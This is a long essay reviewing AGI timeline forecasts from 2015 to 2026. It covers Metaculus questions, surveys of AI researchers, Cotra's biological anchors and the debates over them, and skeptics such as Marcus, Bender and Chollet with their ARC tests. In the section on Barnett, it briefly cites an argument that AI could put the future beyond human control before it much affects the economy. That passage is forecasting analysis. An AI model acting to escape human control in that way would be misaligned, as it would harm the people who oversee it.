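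The Metaculus crowd's date for the easy question began at 2055 and fell to about 2033 after GPT-3. Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted that it reached a low of 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021 and fell to 2036 in April 2022. Nobody in the thread could explain the rise with confidence, though one commenter wondered whether it happened because there was still no GPT-4. For the hard question, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the crowd's date was October 2031 in 2023, down from mid-2057 a year earlier.

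Most forecasters who explained the April 2022 drop attributed it to PaLM. One argued that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another said that PaLM was predictable from existing scaling laws but still removed uncertainty about whether they would hold. That is a good reason to update, but only slightly for a forecaster who already expected the laws to hold. A third thought the crowd had been badly out of line with the field before the drop. The crowd had also changed. About 60 people joined the easy question within days, an increase of roughly 20 per cent, and Metaculus gives recent predictions extra weight.

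### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts project, and her colleagues wrote to every researcher who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 people who replied in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In summer 2022, according to AI Impacts, respondents to a new survey put that date at 2059. The expected wait had fallen by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.

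The wording of the question affected the answers far more than the six years between the surveys did. Grace also asked in 2016 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This should happen at about the same time as machines become able to do every task, yet the median answer was 2138. The later survey's headline date of 2059 leaves out the occupations question, so it relies on the question about tasks, which had produced much earlier dates. Respondents were also inconsistent about a certain image-recognition task, saying that AI would have an even chance of doing it by 2020 when asked for a year, but giving the same 50 per cent chance when asked how likely it was by 2026.

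Alexander suspected that many respondents had never thought about the question before and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. He compared their forecasts for 32 specific milestones and found that the typical predicted date moved three years later over six years. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. They also expected five milestones to take between 4 and 10 years, but Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met all five three months later. Such large errors about current AI make the researchers' forecasts for 2059 unreliable.

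### What laboratory staff expected

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, that half of them expected it within 15 years, or by about 2035. That was decades earlier than the dates in surveys of researchers. But the vote was mostly a way to bond, the estimates varied widely, and people who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

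Dario Amodei's account of his own views comes from much later, in February 2026, when he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* about a memo he had written at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new methods matter little compared with a short list of inputs. He recalled seven: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers in a large network stable. He dated the memo to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which would place it in mid-2018.

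The memo, as Amodei described it, gives no year for AGI. He said that when he saw language models scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps an even chance that scaling would lead where he hoped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he also dated the group's conviction to 2019 and 2020. Recollections of having been right deserve some suspicion, but "AI and compute", which Amodei co-wrote in May 2018, shows that he was already studying the trend. He also recalls less certainty than people now tend to attribute to early believers in scaling.

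### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Main reasons or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2015 | AI matches people at 95% of valuable work | 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 | Judgement, with half of progress coming from compute |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2061 | Survey |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2138 | Same survey, different wording |
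| OpenAI staff | Early 2020 | AGI | Half expect it within 15 years | Informal vote |
| Cotra | July 2020 | TAI | 50% by about 2050 | Biological anchors |
| Irpan | August 2020 | As in 2015 | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 | Better tools, unlabelled data, larger role for compute |
| Metaculus, easy question | August 2020 | One system passes several tests | 2032 | GPT-3 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | AGI | Median about 2029 | Cotra's model with his own inputs |
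| Metaculus, easy question | October 2021 | As above | 2047 | Unclear |
| Metaculus, easy question | April 2022 | As above | 2036 | PaLM, new participants |
| Cotra | August 2022 | TAI, with a lower bar | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 | Automated AI research, shorter horizons, fast progress |
| AI researchers | Summer 2022 | Machines do every task | 50% by 2059 | Survey |
| Nordby | September 2022 | AGI | Median about 2030 | GPT-3, Chinchilla, hardware sales |
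| Barnett | December 2022 | World output grows over 30% in a year | Median 2047, most likely about 2035 | ChatGPT, his own model, larger budgets |
| Metaculus, hard question | 2023 | One system passes harder tests | October 2031 | Progress in language models |

### Near-term agreement behind the medians

The medians in the table are decades apart, but some of the forecasts behind them are close together on the early dates that mattered most for planning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey and reanalyses the one from 2016, gives more than the medians. Researchers saw a 10 per cent chance by 2032 in the earlier survey and by 2034 in the later one. Irpan's 10 per cent year in 2020 was 2035, and Cotra's was 2031, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's review of her report. These four dates span four years, while the corresponding medians run from 2045 to 2060.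 The agreement is only approximate, because the forecasts are for different events and the surveys asked about the most demanding one.

Quoting only a median can therefore mislead. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced Cotra's revision, and a reader asked for the title to include the 15 per cent chance by 2030 because people might otherwise conclude that they were safe until 2040.

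Forecasters disagreed about the near term. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5 per cent chance that he would do so by 2050. Cotra's figure for 2030 was 15 per cent, though for a different event.

Specific predictions can show where forecasters disagree better than either kind of number. A commenter on Barnett's post had much longer timelines than most people on the forum and put significant weight on AGI never arriving. He still accepted most of Kokotajlo's story for 2022 and 2023, but disagreed about 2024, when Kokotajlo expected AI to manage simple errands such as ordering a USB stick online. They could check this disagreement within two years, even though their dates were decades apart.

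### Do repeated revisions show a mistake?

When Nordby settled on 2050 after AlphaGo, he had in mind the rule that anyone who expects to shorten their timeline next year should shorten it now. He still ended up moving his date another twenty years. He used the same reasoning against people with late dates. Someone who was surprised by the previous decade's progress and still says 2080 must once have believed in an even later date, and many would find on reflection that they never did.

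A forecaster can revise in the same direction several times without breaking the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that scaling keeps working and brings AGI in 2035, and a 70 per cent chance that it stalls and AGI comes in 2065. The average date is 2056. If models keep improving and the 30 per cent rises to 60 and then to 90, the average moves to 2047 and then to 2038. Both revisions make the date earlier, but neither corrects an error. The forecasters of 2020–2022 were also all watching the same few models, so ten of them moving their dates earlier is much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

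Some later forecasts named later years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put their even-odds year between 2040 and 2050, earlier than Grace's respondents did in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their even-odds year from 2062 to 2076. Some early forecasts proved wrong, including one based on GPT-3 that its author revisits in *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023). The forecast rested on the theory that a model better than people at predicting text might be generally intelligent. An analysis of older AI questions on Metaculus also found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred.

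The reasons forecasters gave for changing their minds are better evidence of a mistake than the direction in which their forecasts moved. Cotra could have considered automated AI research and checked the price of compute in 2020. Barnett said he changed his mind because he had not known what GPT-3 could do, which he also could have found out at the time. The Metaculus crowd, whose forecast moved from 2032 to 2047 and back to 2036, seems to have made a different mistake by overreacting first to one model and then to the wait for the next.

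Kokotajlo, quoted by Alexander, says that many people reconsider at once because a striking new model prompts them to revisit the question, and that they then change their minds because of arguments they could have considered before. Social pressure may also affect how much they revise their forecasts. Cotra wrote that a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise it slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

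## Why did many researchers doubt that larger language models would lead to general AI?

Few researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that teaches computers to handle human language, thought that scale would be enough. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in the field in mid-2022. It asked whether existing methods, with all the computation and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 per cent agreed, although respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would.

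Branwen attributed much of the doubt to inattention. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* criticises people for still judging AI by old Google Translate output and YouTube's cheapest automatic captions, and for never thinking to extend the power laws. But researchers hadn't ignored GPT-3. The paper describing it won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in December 2020, and 57 per cent of the NLP researchers surveyed agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Branwen was right that few of them thought scaling alone would be enough, but many had seen the results and still thought something else was needed.

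### Does a lower loss make a model smarter soon enough?

One of the best-informed doubters was nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who worked in NLP, ran a chatbot built on GPT-2 and later criticised Cotra's report. Within days of GPT-3's announcement, nostalgebraist (2020) called the paper disappointing, arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and doubting its ability to learn from examples in its input. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, one example helped but further examples added little. For arithmetic, the researchers included 50 solved sums in the input, but nostalgebraist argued that someone who can add would learn nothing from the fiftieth.

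Perhaps the examples only showed GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use. Another blogger, janus, found support for this in French-to-English translation. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt a translation, and might continue the text in French instead.

Kokotajlo replied that the paper had confirmed the important prediction that the same design would keep improving as it grew. Another commenter pointed to tasks on which scores rose suddenly at the largest model size. The blogger nostalgebraist thought most of those jumps looked like noise. Nostalgebraist also expected people to keep preferring models trained further for a particular task, and later admitted being blindsided when OpenAI began selling access to a model that customers instructed in plain language.

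*Larger language models may disappoint you*, which nostalgebraist wrote in July 2021, sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, without new ideas, so somebody will.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the entropy of text, where no pattern remains to be learned.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
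4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and denied the fourth. The third is close to Branwen's pretraining thesis, but it describes a limit and gives no idea how quickly models approach it. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one order of magnitude of compute, the scaling trends matter a great deal. If it takes a hundred, they hardly matter. The abilities that people mean by AGI might all depend on the last sliver of loss above the floor.

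The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist gave several reasons to doubt this:

- **Small models could already do much of it.** On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its input did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, after ordinary training on each task.
- **Prompts are a poor measure of ability.** A larger model may be better at the task, or only better at guessing which task the researcher has in mind. In one of janus's experiments, GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when asked in plain English and 76 per cent when the request looked like Python documentation.
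- **The failures stayed just as strange.** Larger models made sense for longer stretches before they broke down. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, reappears alive in hospital, and the text turns into a cheerful film review.

Branwen had measured progress by counting how many generated poems it took to find a good one. The number fell from between 50 and 100 with GPT-2 to about five with GPT-3. nostalgebraist didn't dispute the improvement but thought this measure could be misleading. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test has usually mastered half the material, but a language model might get the same score by failing at random on questions of every kind, which would make it hard to tell what it could do reliably.

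In reply, janus argued that small gains in reliability can have large effects. As with all-or-nothing test scores, if one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of finishing from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. This is a good answer because it shows how larger models could be far more capable even if, as nostalgebraist argued, they are just less error-prone versions of small ones.

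nostalgebraist expected larger models to be useful but banal, with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and thought that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast was wrong, as the later results on everyday reasoning and unfamiliar puzzles show. But those results don't prove the fourth step as the enthusiasts meant it, because developers did more than enlarge their models. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist wrote of often reasoning by producing a stream of suggestions and then stepping back to criticise them, which meant rejecting most, but doubted that everyone thinks this way. GPT-3 had no such critic, and once it had written a mistake it tended to build on it. Developers later trained models to work through a problem at length and correct themselves before answering, which supplies some of what nostalgebraist thought was missing.

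### Marcus and Davis on everyday reasoning

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, entered the beginnings of short stories for them. GPT-3's continuations were fluent and often absurd:

- Someone with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."
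- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.
- A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but his French bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit.
- Asked where some clothes were after their owner had left them at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world. They gave it a story about a thirsty person who couldn't smell a drink containing grape juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Grape juice isn't poisonous, but stories with those details often end in death. GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, so they concluded that more data made a model more fluent but not more trustworthy.

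Marcus and Davis's article gave an incomplete picture of how often GPT-3 failed. They published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), and GPT-3 passed nearly half. They warned against using the collection as a benchmark. Some of the failures were also debatable, because the task was to continue a story and stories can contain odd events. nostalgebraist defended several continuations that Marcus and Davis had marked as nonsense, and thought one would make a great opening for a story.

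Rewording a question could also produce the right answer. When Marcus and Davis asked GPT-3 whether the mixture of juices was dangerous or safe, it chose safe. In *Is GPT 3 capable of reasoning*, a forum user put some of Marcus's old GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 as if interviewing Stephen Hawking, and it handled them well. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. This unpredictability is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3, but weaker evidence against the claim that it had learned something about juice. Both matter for forecasting, since developers can train a model to make more reliable use of an ability it already has.

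### Did larger models stop making these mistakes?

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple questions it gets wrong, a larger model answers them a year or two later, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander tried 15 of the old prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. It answered most of them correctly and also did well on similar questions he made up to check that OpenAI hadn't simply added Marcus's examples.

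Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that he had retested only the failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. They reran their whole collection, using one setting instead of the two they had mostly used before, and found only a slight gain. The new version also did worse on some questions. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs, minus two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

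| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, 157 tests | GPT-3, 2020 | 45% right, 10% flawed |
| Whole collection, 80 tests | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 50% right, 10% flawed |
| 9 prompts that GPT-2 had failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 prompts that GPT-3 had failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 4.5 right, counting one half-right answer |
| The same 15 prompts | GPT-4, 2023 | All right |

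Their objection was sound because GPT-3's answers vary between attempts, so even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second try. But 80 examples are too few to tell a gain of five percentage points from chance, and their grading was strict. For example, they marked an answer about eating soup without a spoon wrong because it offered a fork as an alternative, after sensibly suggesting that the diner ask for a spoon. They also agreed that the new version's mistakes were subtler and less bizarre.

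Neither test isolated the effect of size, because OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions. In 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported a perfect score for GPT-4, but that result has the same problem. Readers also suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in its training data, because the questions were famous by then. One reader changed a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

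The evidence supports Alexander's prediction that new models would soon fix these mistakes. He was careful not to claim more. A slightly improved version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might also fix a mistake that a critic had pointed out, yet be no closer to human intelligence. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that it probably did. Correcting individual errors could not settle that question, but the repeated corrections do show that failing an easy question was poor evidence of a permanent limit.

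### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The model's training data contains the expressions but not the things they are about.

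They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It handles small talk, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

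Bender and Koller argued that no stock of earlier conversations would be enough, because people constantly find themselves in new situations and say new things about them. They were anticipating the obvious objection that the internet contains far more than two people's small talk, including accounts of bear attacks, instructions for making weapons, and computer programs listed beside their output.

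Researchers can test whether a model can cope with something new. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked it to use each one in a sentence. It succeeded in all six trials. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the paper's headline results and was puzzled that the researchers hadn't tested it on a larger scale. Six trials are weak evidence, but GPT-4's answers to the prompts about furniture and spilled drinks also suggest that models can cope with new situations.

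Bender and Koller could still say that such a model manipulates words without understanding them. In the 2022 survey, NLP researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this question, because if a model without meaning in their sense can give good advice about bears, then AGI doesn't require meaning in that sense. Their argument matters for timelines because it predicts that the octopus will fail, and the evidence since 2020 has gone against that prediction. Many leading models also learn from images now, so the argument no longer describes them exactly.

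### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to how the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, a model that needs ten times the data to reach a higher score may be no more intelligent than its predecessor.

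He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

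Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation later produced two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, preview (December 2024) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute |
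| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 100% with the more helpful set-up |

Scores on the first version of ARC support part of Chollet's argument. They rose by only about five percentage points over four years of larger models, then jumped with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Making models like GPT-3 larger was not enough to solve ARC during those years, but o3 showed that a system built on a language model could solve it.

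Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. Their programs had to run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to methods that adapt to each puzzle during the test.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the two set-ups let it remember different things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard set-up let the model carry forward only the notes it saved. The other preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed it when it grew too long. Constantin (2026) credits the surrounding software for the higher score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That is only partly fair, because the software preserved the model's own work and did not give it the rules of the games.

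Astra also learned the games quickly, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is evidence against the claim that models can only repeat patterns from their training data.

### Learning from little experience and learning on the job

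Chollet's point about efficiency is harder to settle. The count of actions on ARC-AGI-3 covers only what a player does during the test. It leaves out prior experience, which for a person is a few decades of life and for a model is training on far more text than anyone could read. Chollet's definition includes that experience, and by that measure models may still learn much less efficiently than people. Astra has already overtaken the typical player on these games if only the time to learn a new task counts. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games can test only a small part of that.

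People also learn on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, hears about them and is much more useful after six months. GPT-3's parameters stayed the same however long someone used it, and anything it picked up from its input was gone in the next conversation. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this was still a major obstacle to replacing workers, because a user can't coach a model over months the way a manager coaches an employee. Developers can store notes, supply longer inputs or retrain a model on its past work. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how helpful memory can be within a single game, but not that a model can build up skill over a year in a job.

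### Barnett's reasons for a long delay

Barnett accepted that AI might keep improving and asked what would happen afterwards. His *Three reasons to expect long AI timelines* (April 2021) concerns the date when AI transforms the economy, which could come long after a laboratory builds a capable system. He expected a long wait for three reasons:

- **Slow adoption.** Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and firms might take as long to reorganise around AI.
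- **Overestimated generality.** People see a machine do something that takes intelligence in a person and assume that it can do much else besides. They had made this mistake since the 1950s.
- **Regulation.** Governments restrict technologies that frighten voters or threaten jobs, and general AI would do both.

These reasons do not depend on any flaw in language models, so improving the models would not directly refute them. Kokotajlo had already partly answered them in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), where he argued that AI could put the future beyond human control before it much affected economic growth. If so, what the leading laboratories have built matters more than how quickly other firms adopt it when estimating how much time is left to make AI safe. AI that automates AI research, which Cotra later made central to her forecast, also needs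 only a few customers, and they would be eager to use it.

Barnett cut his estimate of the regulatory delay in 2022, but his warning about generality still has some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

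## What was said against the biological anchors report, and what did its defenders reply?

Some critics of Cotra's report shared these doubts about language models, but most of the argument was over whether forecasters can use the human brain to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who at nineteen had forecast self-improving AI for 2020. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988 and ending with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy three weeks later.

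### Watts and operations

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because brains and chips will use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers can draw that much power. He thought the comparison seems more sensible for computation only because people know less about how it is used. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

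Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) treats computation as that better measure. One reader objected that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that somebody must first show that the amount of computation one needs is evidence of how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the total evolution used is relevant as an upper limit.

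Scaling laws partly support Karnofsky because they show that models improve with compute. But no scaling law implies that a network reaches human ability when it does as much computation as a brain. The evidence is therefore much better for using compute to measure progress than for using the brain's computation as the threshold for human ability.

### Moravec and the thirty-year rule

Yudkowsky's main historical example was Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain at 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra would say that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could have known to include it in 1988, when networks more than a few layers deep didn't work and most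 AI programs needed no large training run. He expected Cotra's estimate to fail in a similar way, because of some change in method that would look obvious afterwards.

Readers pointed out that Moravec hadn't quite made this forecast. In his book, he expected the necessary computing power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and one heading put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. In later writing, he also tied the date to when the hardware would become cheap. Karnofsky thought that even a forecast of 2010–2020 would have been impressive for 1988, when most people assumed that nothing of the kind was coming. Moravec's forecast is therefore a better example of Yudkowsky's other point, that the quantity a forecaster needs to estimate depends on how people are building AI at the time, than of a failed date.

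Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 was exactly thirty years from 2020. Karnofsky thought past forecasts fitted the rule badly, and noted that his own median was 40 years away while several people who had used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. Barnett, who had collected the forecasts on a chart, then fitted a line to them. The line matched the rule poorly until he removed every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary. The fit was then tolerable, with a median forecast 25 years ahead.

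A perfect fit would suggest that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer sounds reasonable, but it would not show whether 2050 was too early or too late. Yudkowsky particularly suspected the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated by judgement. When his character in the dialogue learns this, he says he had been wondering which adjustable number produced the thirty years.

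### Would researchers find a cheaper way?

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky applied a similar rate to past results. At that rate, researchers using only 2017 designs could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and 2006 methods could have reproduced any 2021 result with about fifty times the compute. But in 2006 nobody knew how to turn that much extra compute into better results. The team that won a 2007 prize for predicting film ratings combined 107 small models because a single large one would not have helped.

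This is one of Yudkowsky's best arguments. Hernandez and Brown, whose measurements Cotra used, had warned that their method can't count an improvement that makes something possible for the first time. Yudkowsky expected more such improvements before 2050, since researchers are always looking for methods that need less compute and were unlikely to wait decades to train a brain-sized network with 2020 methods.

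The most popular comment on his essay, by Shulman, defended Cotra's attention to hardware. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Much of the progress in software also depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments and some methods become attractive only on fast machines. Karnofsky added that neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, so he saw little reason to be confident that something else would replace them by 2040.

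Yudkowsky's own position was less consistent than his criticism of the report. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would plateau not far beyond GPT-3. If so, AGI might need more compute than Cotra estimated, or an invention whose date nobody could predict. Yet he also called her dates too late. His imaginary opponent raises this problem in the essay, and he concedes that there is "some justice" to it. He then separates the claim that biological estimates reveal almost nothing about the date from his personal expectation that AGI would come sooner. The essay makes a strong case for the claim about biological estimates, but his expectation of earlier AGI depends on new methods whose timing he said he could not predict.

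### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the critics' objections. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated, and he thought compute was probably not the only obstacle. He valued the report because it estimates when compute will be so plentiful that it would be surprising if nobody had found a way to use it.

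| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Other estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | Up to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

These figures depend partly on the forecaster's temperament. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. He lowered the figure to 50 per cent because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

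Karnofsky's defence answers the charge that Cotra had relied entirely on one method, since she had allowed for both routes that needed less compute and other obstacles. But accepting it means giving up the report's most famous result. If the report only bounds how late AI is likely to come, it gives no reason to prefer 2050 to 2030, and Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that people who expected AI soon for other reasons need not change their minds. Cotra had claimed more, treating the output as a rough central estimate.

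The bound also assumes that something close to existing networks would work if it were large enough and trained for long enough. Yudkowsky thought this was probably false, while Karnofsky thought it was probably true. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply doubted it for a different reason. The commenter argued that developers had been lucky that the internet was full of text to predict, and that there might be no comparable supply of data for the other skills AGI requires. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build training environments and collect data. The first commenter replied that data looks easy to buy because people mostly notice the tasks for which someone has already bought it. This is a good reply, because hiring 2,000 people helps only if they know what to build.

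### How much rests on cheaper hardware?

In 2022, nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford even the compute needed to repeat evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) dismisses this objection, arguing that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that Cotra did useful work by calculating what follows from hers.

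Cotra's figures show that the strength of nostalgebraist's objection depends on the anchor. If compute stopped getting cheaper in 2025, while budgets and algorithms followed her trends up to the ceilings she set, the short-horizon anchor's date would move only from 2037 to about 2043. The medium-horizon anchor would not become affordable until about 2220, because the training run would cost $75 trillion even with the best algorithms she allowed for. That anchor has the largest weight and contains her median, so nostalgebraist was right about the number that people quoted, though someone who believed in short horizons could have ignored the objection.

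In passing, nostalgebraist also warned readers not to put much trust in Cotra's rough estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2026, Alexander thought this warning had mattered more than the argument about hardware.

### Averages and single numbers

David Roodman, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, questioned whether Cotra should average rival hypotheses. Her anchors are competing accounts of what training requires, and at most one of them is roughly right. Averaging them is different from averaging several measurements of one thing, which usually reduces the error because mistakes in different directions partly cancel. Cotra's weights are her guesses at the probability that each account is correct, and the combined curve can be no better than those guesses.

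The median is weak evidence of the anchors' quality. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the model's estimates. Adding one absurdly low anchor and one absurdly high one with equal weights would also barely move the median.

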